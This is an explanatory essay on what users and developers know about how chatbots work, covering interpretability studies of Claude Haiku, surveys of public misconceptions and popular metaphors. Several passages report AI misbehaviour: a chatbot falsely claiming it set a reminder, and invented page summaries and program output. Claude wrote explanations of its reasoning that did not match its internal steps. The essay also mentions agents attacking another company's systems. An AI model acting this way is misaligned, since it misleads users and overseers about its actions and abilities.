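Researchers still disagree about whether many overlapping rules amount to an algorithm. The dispute is partly about what the word means, but Nikankin and colleagues reasonably argue that a proper algorithm should not fail on some ordinary sums and succeed on others. The answer may also vary between models. Some models split long numbers into single digits and need extra steps to recombine them, and researchers have found that even tiny networks trained on the same kind of addition can learn different methods.

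### A chip whose design is known

These explanations can't be checked against a known correct account of how Haiku works, because nobody has one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of their own field, neuroscience, on a machine whose workings are known, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough to run old video games in a simulation. Jonas and Kording then studied the simulated chip as neuroscientists would study a brain, while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

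They removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some others stopped only one game. Those transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as adders, that the game happened to need at that point, but a naive investigator might have concluded that some were specific to Donkey Kong. The activity of some other transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although they had no direct connection with it.

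Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Some of the methods found real features of the chip, including its clock signal, but none led to this description. The researchers had complete data and could run any experiment they liked, but they judged that the results fell well short of a satisfying understanding.

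This result is strong evidence against the idea that a full list of parts and connections is enough to understand a system, but it is less damaging to the work on addition. Jonas and Kording say they might have learned more by removing transistors if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, and that someone who knew how the chip encodes numbers might be able to look specifically for an adder. The language model researchers did much the same by running thousands of sums. They also predicted which answers would change and how, which is a harder test than checking whether a game starts. But language models have no equivalent of the engineering textbook to settle what Haiku's answer of 91 means.

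Researchers can fully explain a network if it is small enough and does only one task. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), researchers fully verified a small model trained only to add whole numbers. They then put it inside a larger untrained network, trained the combination to subtract as well, and found that it reused much of the adding machinery. Haiku's adding machinery, by contrast, shares its weights with everything else the model can do.

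### How much of a model researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a share of the prompts the researchers chose, though it is often mistaken for a share of the model. They say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Some of the failures have a known cause. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it wrote "B" because it had marked B as the correct option. The graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because this depended on attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. In another case, the researchers scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious software, and the model refused it. They could not trace why it refused,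 because nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was uninterpretable correction.

Cammarata's and Hilton's newer figures concern a model's internal parts, so they don't show what share of a frontier model's behaviour researchers can explain either. In a July 2026 review of the field, Keller and Eisenmann concluded that current methods usually explain only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

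The work is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture from a good graph, and longer to confirm it. At two hours each, someone working full time could study about a thousand prompts a year. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing such graphs for popular open models, so more people can now do this work. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, several groups have since built their own versions of the method.

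Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming at a complete account. The argument for doing so is mostly about safety. Lindsey and colleagues admit that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only weak evidence that it was safe, because their method could easily miss the dangerous part. Ruling out hidden faults, as Amodei wants to do, requires much fuller coverage. Lindsey and colleagues also argue for exploring a model before forming a theory, since a researcher who only tests guesses has to think of the right guess first. Few people would have guessed, for example, the pairing of "about 92" with "ends in 5".

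Others would rather have partial tools that work now. The researchers writing on Neuronpedia want the field to gain practical insights with its existing tools and let that experience guide the next methods. Keller and Eisenmann describe one such tool, a simple classifier that Bürger and colleagues trained on the internal activity of Llama-3-8B. It told unambiguous true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. A company could use it to filter out some falsehoods without knowing how the model writes a sentence. The circle of months is a reason for care, because the model may not be using the information that researchers can read in it. A filter can work even if the model doesn't use that information, but nobody can be sure that it will keep working when the subject changes.

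A partial explanation of a model may be enough to find one fault, but guaranteeing that the model has none requires a nearly complete explanation. Nothing published so far comes close to that for a leading chatbot.

### What each side can take from it

Before the study, Anthropic's developers already knew everything the preprint lists as expert knowledge, but they could not have told from it whether Haiku carried the 1 when adding. The study answered that question, although Guest and colleagues could say of Haiku, as of the staircase lamp, that the researchers found nothing inside it but arithmetic.

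Amodei's narrower claim, that developers don't know the procedures inside their models, fits the evidence better, as does his belief that people can discover them. But addition is close to the easiest case, because it has one right answer and researchers can list every small sum. Success with it is weak evidence of how soon anyone will be able to explain why a model gives an unwarranted compliment.

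People who think a good record is enough can also cite this example. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested Llama 3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums, and it got 98 per cent of them right. Someone who only wants to add two such numbers can decide from that score whether 200 wrong answers are too many, without knowing how the model adds.

An explanation of how a model adds is more useful when nobody can list all the cases in which it will need to, as with sums hidden in citations and calendars. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that finding a general addition mechanism in Llama 3.1-8B is a reason to trust the model on untested kinds of addition, as long as the model keeps using that mechanism and the mechanism controls the answer. The second condition can fail. Feucht and colleagues examined month questions that the model got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October.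 In 63 per cent of their tests on such questions, the model had computed the correct sum (30 in this example) but failed to turn it into the right month.

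## How users' ignorance differs from developers'

Until researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, neither its users nor its developers knew its method. But many users are also wrong about things developers know, such as whether a chatbot looks up its answers.

### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and its partner Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the published data, reports that 45 per cent chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". The best option, chosen by 28 per cent, was that it uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next. A further 21 per cent thought it follows a script, and 6 per cent thought a person in the background writes each answer. The pollsters weighted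 the sample to represent the country and gave a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points.

Experience with chatbots made no visible difference on this question. Among regular users, 27 per cent chose word prediction and 44 per cent the database. Frequent users and college graduates did somewhat better on another question, about how these systems learn to write. Overall, 39 per cent knew that the systems had processed huge amounts of text, while 33 per cent believed that programmers had written down rules for writing.

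Some of the wrong answers are understandable. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so a user who has seen a list of websites appear has some reason to think the chatbot looks up its answers. The product adds the pages it finds to the model's input, but the model still writes the reply token by token. Popular slogans about AI may also have shaped what people believe.

*How do people think AI works?* argues that people who believe chatbots look up answers in a database are likely to trust them too much. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The survey found that only 51 per cent knew what "hallucination" means when applied to AI, and the analysis concludes that half the public doesn't know that AI can make things up. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 American adults two months later, suggests that unfamiliarity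 with the word explains part of this result. In it, 46.6 per cent had heard that AI can "hallucinate", but 74.4 per cent agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong, and fewer than 9 per cent believed that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. Many people therefore probably misunderstand how chatbots work but know that their answers can be wrong.

Eom and colleagues also found that 41.5 per cent at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while about a third disagreed. The statement is ambiguous. Chatbots do usually wait for a prompt, but if the statement means that these systems never do anything people didn't ask for, the OpenAI agents that attacked another company's systems in July 2026 are a counterexample.

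Other users make the opposite mistake. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Rapp and colleagues on how people react when ChatGPT produces nonsense. People with a background in computer science, or long experience of language models, assumed it was an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, found it uncanny and became more afraid of AI in general. Technical training evidently helps people classify a strange reply, but it doesn't enable them to explain what produced it.

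The newest and most discouraging of these surveys is Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, from July 2026. In it, 59 per cent of 5,154 American adults said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 per cent in late 2024. Respondents then judged whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, and got 48 per cent right on average. People who use AI every day got 49 per cent right, though 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. These scores are less damning if respondents could also answer that they weren't sure, but daily users still did hardly any better than everyone else.

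Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the Rutgers report, concluded that "use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". The comparison between daily users and others can't establish that by itself, because people who already feel confident about AI may be more likely to use it daily.

### Feeling that one understands

Psychologists had described this kind of overconfidence long before chatbots. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work, people rated their understanding lower. Someone who can easily picture a zip closing may never have noticed that they can't say what the slider does to the teeth. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

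In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) give reasons to expect the same illusion with digital technology. People who can operate something in front of them easily mistake that for knowing how it works. The technology also has many layers, so it is hard to tell where a complete explanation would stop, and people rarely have to give one.

They tested this on 170 students in April and May 2023, when ChatGPT was about five months old. Most were at university, and none studied computer science. On scales from 1 to 7, the students rated how well they understood how ChatGPT works, how likely they were to submit ready-made text from it in an assignment, and how morally acceptable that would be. Next, 80 of them had to explain, step by step and without gaps, how ChatGPT produces its responses. The other 90 read a message, based on one from a real university,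 that warned students against submitting such text. Then all the students gave the three ratings again.

The students' average rating of their own understanding started at 4.17. It fell among those who had to explain ChatGPT, as it had for zips and locks. It rose among those who read the warning, although the warning contained nothing about how ChatGPT works. Elsayed and Verheyen suggest that these students may have felt they were supposed to understand it better, or that any information at all about a chatbot gives people a sense of understanding it. The second suggestion is believable because about 36 per cent of the written explanations described what ChatGPT is for rather than how it works, as in "I ask it questions and it answers me".

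The students' willingness to submit ChatGPT's text didn't change in either group. At the start, students who thought they understood ChatGPT well had been more willing to submit its text, with a correlation of 0.40, and the researchers had expected that lowering students' confidence in their understanding would make them less willing.

This is weak evidence that understanding makes no difference to how people use chatbots. The question was only about cheating, which students rated as unlikely from the start (2.90 on average), so the rating had little room to fall. It did not cover other uses, such as asking ChatGPT to check spelling or explain a rash. Elsayed and Verheyen also suggest that students may not care how ChatGPT works as long as it is useful.

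The instructions were also flawed. They told students to consider how ChatGPT's information is "selected, verified, and worded", but the procedure that generates a reply has no separate verification step, so a student who fully understood ChatGPT would have had to object to the question.

A developer who tried the same exercise as the students would also get stuck, but much later. The developer could write pages about tokens, layers and reward signals before having to explain how these particular weights produce this particular answer. Textbooks cover most of what the students left out.

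### Asking for the impossible

Users' beliefs about what a chatbot can do also show up in their requests. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), O'Brien, Alves and colleagues studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it could only receive and return text, and could not open a web page, run a program or recall an earlier conversation.

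The researchers had language models search 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python for signs of eight misconceptions, then reviewed the likely cases themselves. They found 450 conversations in which the user assumed an ability the chatbot lacked. Users expected it to read something on the internet in 221 of these, treated it as a calculator in 85, wanted it to run code in 84, and asked for a picture or other non-text output in 62. A handful of users typed "clear", apparently believing this would wipe the conversation.

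The chatbot's replies often reinforced the users' mistake. When one user asked for a reminder to call somebody in two days, it replied that it had set one for 2 p.m. Another user gave it a link to documentation and received "key points from the linked website", which described a different method from the one on the page. A third asked which of eleven numbers add up to 389, and got a short program followed by its supposed output, which included two numbers that weren't on the list.

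Only 30.7 per cent of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal. The share was 62.9 per cent when users wanted pictures and the like, and no user made that request in a second conversation. For requests involving web pages, the share was 25.3 per cent, and 18 per cent of the users who made this mistake repeated it in another conversation. The researchers identified users by their internet addresses, which is only roughly accurate. Users may repeat the mistake with web pages because an invented summary looks just like a real one, while a missing picture is obvious. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who meet with a refusal may instead give up on the chatbot and disappear from the records.

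These numbers can't measure how common the misconceptions are. The models used for the search will have missed some cases, and a user who asks for something the chatbot can't do may only be testing it. The conversations are also old. Many current chatbots can search the web and run code, so the same requests would often be sensible today.

But that hasn't made things simpler for users, because such abilities depend on the product as well as the model. Two chat windows can look alike and use the same model, yet differ in whether they can open a link. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that products should show which abilities they have and lack outside the conversation, for instance with icons. Asking the chatbot what it can do is unreliable because it may make up the answer. But whoever set up the WildChat chatbot could have corrected any of these users in a sentence.

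### Secrecy, training and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company knows how its system works but won't tell. The second is a lack of technical training, when an explanation is available but most people can't read it. The third is the scale of systems that learn from data. They have so many parts, interacting in such complicated ways, that even an expert with full access can't follow how they reach a result. Burrell's examples were a network that recognises handwritten digits and a spam filter, both tiny by current standards.

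Each source of ignorance needs a different remedy. Companies can disclose what they now keep secret. Teaching can help a lot with users who think a model looks up its answers in a database, and an hour might be enough to correct that mistake. Ignorance caused by the models' scale requires research like Anthropic's work on how a model does addition.

The reasons a model is opaque depend on the person as well as the system. An Anthropic engineer who uses ChatGPT at home has ample technical training but no access to OpenAI's weights or training data. ChatGPT is opaque to that engineer because of secrecy and scale, while it is opaque to an OpenAI developer who works on the model only because of scale.

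Drivers show why ignorance of the first two kinds is often harmless. Most of them don't know what a camshaft does. If the engine starts to knock, they take the car to a mechanic, who can find the cause because engineers designed the engine and the manufacturer wrote a manual for it. Drivers do need a rough idea of the car's limits, such as how much longer it takes to stop on ice.

Users can learn much of what they don't know about chatbots by asking someone who knows. They can take a course or ask a developer how training works, and they can ask the company that runs a chatbot whether it can open links. But most developers don't know why a chatbot gave one particular answer, and there is no manual for the weights that they could consult. They may offer an explanation based on the chatbot's training, or an informed guess.

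A mechanic in an ordinary garage could not have told the owner of a Volkswagen diesel that its software was designed to cheat in emissions tests. But people at Volkswagen knew, so investigators could eventually get the truth from them. If nobody at a company knows how its model arrives at an answer, investigators cannot get that explanation from the company.

Developers can now explain a few of the things their models do. Anthropic's researchers, for example, can explain how its model Haiku adds two small numbers. But some users know far more than any developer about the subject they are asking about, and users have sometimes noticed a fault before the developers did.

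Wood and Rebera build on Burrell's work to separate opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice to people who could understand it but lack the training or the time. Even experts may lack the time, because a company may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. A system is opaque in principle if no human, user or developer, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera think that large language models are opaque in both ways. "In principle" seems too strong, because one of their grounds is that people may not yet know the mathematics or natural laws that govern a system, and people could still discover these. For example, Haiku's way of adding would have fitted their description before 2025, but it no longer does.

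### Between user and developer

Application developers, who build products on a model that someone else trained, know some things that the other two groups cannot be sure of.

| Question | User | Application developer | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does training adjust the weights? | Can learn it | Can learn it | Knows |
| Can this product search the web? | Has to find out | Knows | Knows for the company's own products |
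| What does the system prompt say? | Usually can't see it | Wrote it | Knows for the company's own products |
| What text did the model learn from? | Usually a secret | Usually a secret | Has the records |
| How did the weights produce this answer? | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Rarely knows |

The researchers who ran the WildChat chatbot were application developers in this sense. Their software sent OpenAI's models the conversation and a few settings, with no tools, so they knew that the chatbot couldn't open links. OpenAI knew how it had trained the models. When the chatbot invented a summary of a web page, the researchers could have said that the model had no access to the page, and OpenAI could have suggested why training might favour an obliging reply. Probably neither could have traced how the weights produced the invention instead of a refusal.

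If a tutoring service finds its chatbot praising wrong answers in algebra, it can reword the system prompt, add a program that checks the algebra, or switch to another company's model. It usually can't look at the model's weights. If the supplier replaces the model, the chatbot may start to behave differently even though the service has changed nothing.

With an open model such as Olmo 3, the service could inspect the model's internals, but it would need people trained to study them, and those people would face the same problem of scale as the model's developers.

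### Programmers who let a model write the code

The mechanic comparison relies on the assumption that somebody understands ordinary software, because a person wrote it. That is less certain when a programmer has a language model write the code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig tested this in an experiment published in November 2026 as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*.

The researchers analysed the results of 35 students, academic staff and professional programmers. The study used three short Java programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice from the type of customer and the size of the order. Each participant did one task alone, did another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers didn't tell participants that a test of their understanding would follow.

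For the test, the researchers planted small errors in the finished programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus. They put four errors in each of the participant's own two programs and five in a ready-made program for the third task. The participants then had to find them:

| Program | Errors found | Time spent searching | Wrongly marked, as a share of all marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
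| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Participants therefore understood the code they had produced with the chatbot less well than their own, but better than a stranger's. Each program had four errors, so the difference between 88.5 and 80 per cent is about one more missed error for every three programs. But the chatbot cut the average writing time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, which saved far more time than the extra half minute they spent searching.

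Participants whose finished programs contained more of the chatbot's lines, and who had copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each error. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". The analysis of copying was not part of the original plan, so it is more a suggestion for further research than a result.

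This experiment has several limitations. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited whoever they could reach. After the researchers allowed for differences in task and experience, participants took 41.6 seconds to find an error in chatbot-assisted code and 32.5 seconds in their own, a difference that only just passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.043). Part of this difference came from memory, which can help people find errors whether or not they understand the code. Participants said they had simply remembered the original code for 59.3 per cent of the errors they found in their own programs, against 34.3 per cent in the chatbot-assisted ones.

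The programs were very short, and the chatbot was Qwen3-32B with its intermediate reasoning switched off, which is far weaker than the tools many programmers now use. The experiment also didn't cover agents that write whole programs with little supervision. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website, some with an agent and some with a chatbot. Those who used the agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code. But other experiments have found smaller effects, including one with 21 people that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI.

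The participants were fairly good judges of what they didn't know. Those who rated their understanding of a program higher found its errors faster, and all 33 interviewees agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. They were better judges than the daily AI users in the Rutgers survey, perhaps because programmers regularly find out when a program doesn't work.

Even the worst result in this experiment reflects ignorance that people can overcome. In about four minutes, participants found two thirds of the errors in a program they had never seen before. A trained researcher needs far more time to work out how Haiku handles a single prompt. Real software is much longer than these programs and may take weeks to read, but it is written in languages designed for people to read and write, unlike the weights of a language model.

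The developers of language models are programmers too. If they let a model write their training software and didn't read it closely, they could lose track of exactly how training adjusts the weights, which they now know well. They could recover that knowledge by reading the code.

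## What popular explanations get right and wrong

Many people who have never read a technical account of chatbots have heard them called "autocomplete", "stochastic parrots" or "a blurry JPEG of the web". Lin calls these slogans folk theories when people use them as general explanations. Experts use folk theories too, because "folk" describes the kind of explanation rather than the person giving it. Several of the slogans began as narrower arguments, which often hold up better than what people take from the slogans.

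### Autocomplete

A popular slogan compares a chatbot to the phone feature that suggests the next word of a message. It has no single author, but people who use it usually mean that a chatbot writes by predicting one token at a time, which is true. The comparison also helps explain why a chatbot can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, because a likely continuation can still be false.

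Saying that a chatbot predicts the next word misleads people who conclude that it can't prepare for anything further ahead. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes, using the same method as for 36 + 59. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, they set out to show that the model didn't plan and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

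The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same change had no effect at any other point in the prompt. When they tested the method on 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases.

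A model can plan a rhyme and still write one token at a time. At the line break, the network outputs only probabilities for the next token, but its attention layers can also use the numbers it computed there when it produces later tokens. A feature for "rabbit" that is active at the line break can therefore influence "hunger" and "like", which come before the rhyme. Training can encourage this, because the loss on the last word depends partly on calculations the network made at earlier words.

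It is less clear how common such planning is. The Anthropic researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a strict standard for calling something a plan. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word and must shape the words leading up to it. Predicting a later word from the model's activity isn't enough, since anyone can predict the later numbers of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6, whether or not it plans.

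Researchers tested whether models plan words ahead by using sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" is coming. Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, usually chose "an" when it should, and the smallest always chose "a". Disabling the features for the planned word made successful models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening those features helped models that had failed. In rhyming couplets, however, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

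Other results are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin could not reproduce the line-break experiment in four small open models. In one set of 720 lines, a word added at the line break became the first word of the new line 703 times and did not change the rhyme. Jacopin had to use a different method from Anthropic's to look for features, and calls the result a limit on the original finding rather than a refutation. Haiku's rabbit shows that a model can plan ahead while writing one word at a time, but it doesn't show that chatbots generally plan their sentences.

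### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training data "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means involving chance. The phrase "stochastic parrots" was part of a longer argument about the harm such models could do, and much of that argument concerned their training data.

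The training data for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. A model trained on such text can repeat its prejudices. Readers are likely to treat the output as something a person meant, because people automatically imagine a speaker behind fluent text. This tendency explains well why an invented answer can be so convincing.

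The phrase "stochastic parrot" misleads people who take it to mean that a chatbot only repeats or shuffles sentences it has seen. Models do reproduce some passages, especially famous ones, but Lin notes that most of their output recombines patterns from many sources. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" goes further and denies that a model's text is grounded in "any model of the world". One network kept track of an Othello board it had never seen, which is evidence against the broadest reading of that claim.

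Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the same central features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question was in. A system that only stitched together strings of words would be unlikely to share these steps between languages.

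A defender of the phrase could answer that "small" and "petit" occur in similar contexts, so the model may still have learned only how words relate to other words. The experiment does not show that the model intends to communicate anything, and the lack of such an intention was central to the original argument. The results are much stronger evidence against the claim that the model works "haphazardly" than against the claim that it lacks intention.

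### A blurry JPEG

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a faulty photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan of three rooms with areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. The copy showed 14.13 for all three. To save space, the machine had stored one image for labels that looked alike. The wrong labels were legible, so the workers didn't get the warning that blurry ones would have given.

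Chiang suggests that ChatGPT holds a compressed version of the web with much of the detail missing, and fills the gaps with plausible text. This explains well why a chatbot can give the gist of a famous book yet invent a page reference. It also corrects the common belief that a chatbot looks up exact answers in a database.

Opening a JPEG twice gives the same picture, but asking a chatbot the same question twice can give different answers. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply on a computer science blog, therefore compares a model to concentrated orange juice instead. Training removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from juice, and the chatbot adds randomness back when it generates text.

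The JPEG comparison is also incomplete in suggesting that models make things up simply because detail was lost. *Tracing the Thoughts* reports that in Claude, features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Claude answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but normally declines to answer about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, Claude said that Batkin plays chess. It had no facts about Batkin in either case, so missing detail can't explain why it invented an answer only when those features were activated.

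Chiang's argument from arithmetic is also dated. GPT-3 got nearly all two-digit sums right but only 10 per cent of five-digit ones, and Chiang took its apparent failure to carry the 1 as a sign that it had learned only a superficial approximation of arithmetic. The poor results on long sums are good evidence for that conclusion, but the failure to carry is not, because Haiku gets 36 + 59 right without carrying the 1.

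Chiang proposed a test for his JPEG analogy. Saving a JPEG repeatedly makes it worse. If companies became willing to train new models on the output of old ones, and that output was as good as the original text, the analogy would no longer apply. Companies now train on such output, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5. But developers select which output they use, so this doesn't show that unselected output is as good as the original text. The analogy still describes how a model can lose facts, but it is a poor guide to what developers can add through further training.

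### A thinking mind

People often associate the opposite picture, of a chatbot as a mind, with *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper about GPT-4 whose lead author was Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft. The "sparks" were GPT-4's abilities across a wide range of difficult tasks. The paper did not claim that the model had motives or goals of its own. Bubeck later debated Emily Bender, who co-wrote the parrots paper, at an event described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*.

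Thinking of a chatbot as a capable colleague can be useful because it encourages people to give background, explain what they want and ask for a second draft. But it also leads them to expect that the chatbot can explain how it reached an answer. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, its written explanation sometimes included a calculation that they found no trace of inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the suggested answer. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote did match its internal activity.

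This shows that even someone who believes a chatbot has a mind should not rely on its account of its own reasoning. It doesn't settle whether the chatbot has a mind, because people also invent reasons for what they have done.

Treating a chatbot as a person can also confuse people about who is responsible. Lin cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible and held the airline liable. In an interview about the parrot metaphor, Bender, Costello and colleagues also warn that careless metaphors and descriptions of machines as human can hide harms.

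### Lin's four distinctions

Lin's 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus* offers a way to find where such explanations go wrong. It asks readers to keep four pairs or groups of things apart:

- the task developers set in pretraining, and what the finished product does
- the whole range of continuations a model has learned, and the particular reply a user sees
- information in the weights, in the text the model is currently receiving, and in the product's separate storage
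- the ability to do a task, and being an agent with beliefs and aims

People who dismiss a chatbot as "just autocomplete" overlook what a system can do with the tokens its model predicts. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, in which researchers connected an OpenAI model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. All of them predicted tokens, but GeneGPT could use its tokens to query the databases and then read the results.

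Another misconception is that a chatbot gives "the average of the internet". This confuses the learned range with one reply. Suppose a model continues "For dinner we had" with "pasta" at a probability of 0.6, "rice" at 0.3 and "eel" at 0.1. No average of these is a meal. The product picks one, often using a setting called temperature, T, which changes each probability p like this:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ the sum of p^(1/T) over all the options

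| Temperature | Pasta | Rice | Eel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

The weights are the same in every row. Raising the temperature makes the dinners less predictable and eel more likely, and the company chooses the temperature, so blandness is partly a product decision. The slogan is still partly right, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can also favour generic phrasing. Lin cites a study in which stories written with a model's help were individually more creative but more like one another.

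The third distinction is useful to anyone worried about privacy. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy on Monday, and on Thursday the chatbot suggests a recipe without nuts. If the product saved a note about the allergy, deleting Monday's conversation might leave the note in place. If the company also kept a log and later trained on it, the information could affect the weights of a future model, where nobody could simply delete it. People who believe that a chatbot remembers everything, or nothing, won't know whether to ask about saved notes, logs or training.

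Lin also uses the distinctions to criticise publishers' rules on AI, sometimes too severely. The American Psychological Association warns authors that the organisation running an AI system "will likely have access" to what they enter. Lin rightly objects that this treats products with different storage policies alike, but an author with a confidential manuscript is right to be careful when they don't know a product's policy. Lin's article contains no experiment, so it can't show whether people who learn the four distinctions make fewer mistakes.

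### Wolfram's long explanation

Wolfram's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023) is the most detailed of the well-known popular accounts. It starts with the question of where the probabilities come from, which the autocomplete slogan leaves out. Counting phrases on the web won't provide them. English has about 40,000 common words, which makes 1.6 billion possible pairs and about 60 trillion triples. There are more possible 20-word sequences than particles in the universe, so most have never occurred in any text.

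A model has to estimate probabilities for sequences nobody has written. Wolfram compares this to timing a cannonball dropped from several floors of the Tower of Pisa and fitting a line to predict the time from the other floors. He then explains how training adjusts the weights, and how a network represents words as lists of numbers, with "alligator" close to "crocodile" and "turnip" far from "eagle". He also describes how attention brings in earlier words, and one way of using human feedback, in which people rate replies and a second network learns to predict their ratings.

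Wolfram is unusually open about the steps that nobody can justify. A temperature of 0.8 seems to work best for essays, but this value isn't based on any theory. The network adds the numbers for a word to the numbers for its position because people tried this and it worked. Developers split attention into separate "heads", 96 in each of GPT-3's 96 blocks, for the same reason. They also had no theory for predicting how large a network or how much text they would need. After showing some of the weights of GPT-2, Wolfram concludes that "it's complicated in there, and we don't understand it".

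These admissions concern two gaps in knowledge. The first is the lack of a theory of why this design and training produce such good text, and the second is ignorance of what a particular set of weights does. Research since 2023 has begun to address the second, including work on how Haiku adds numbers and finds rhymes, but findings about how one model works do not explain why training works so well in general.

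Wolfram answers the first question by saying that language must be simpler than people thought, and that ChatGPT has implicitly discovered laws of meaning that people could one day write down. This is possible, but the success of a network with 175 billion weights is weak evidence for it. The network could instead have learned a huge number of irregular patterns, as some models seem to do arithmetic with many overlapping rules of thumb. Wolfram also has a commercial interest in the idea, since the essay presents the Wolfram Language, his company's product, as a step towards writing such laws down.

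Parts of the essay describe an older kind of system. Wolfram stresses that the network passes each token through its layers once, without loops, so it can't do long calculations unless it has outside tools. He does mention that the model receives its own earlier output as input, which is a kind of loop. Today's reasoning models use that loop much more.

### "Nobody knows how it works"

This headline may lead readers to think that nobody has found out anything about how chatbots work, whereas a slogan such as "a chatbot is just autocomplete" may lead them to think there is nothing left to find out. Still, the headline is close to what some developers say. *Tracing the Thoughts* states that Anthropic's researchers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

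The word "most" makes that statement more accurate than the headline, and so does the narrower subject, which is how models do things and not how companies make them. An accurate version of the headline would be:

*Developers know how they build and train chatbots, but so far nobody can trace in detail how a trained model arrives at most of its answers.*

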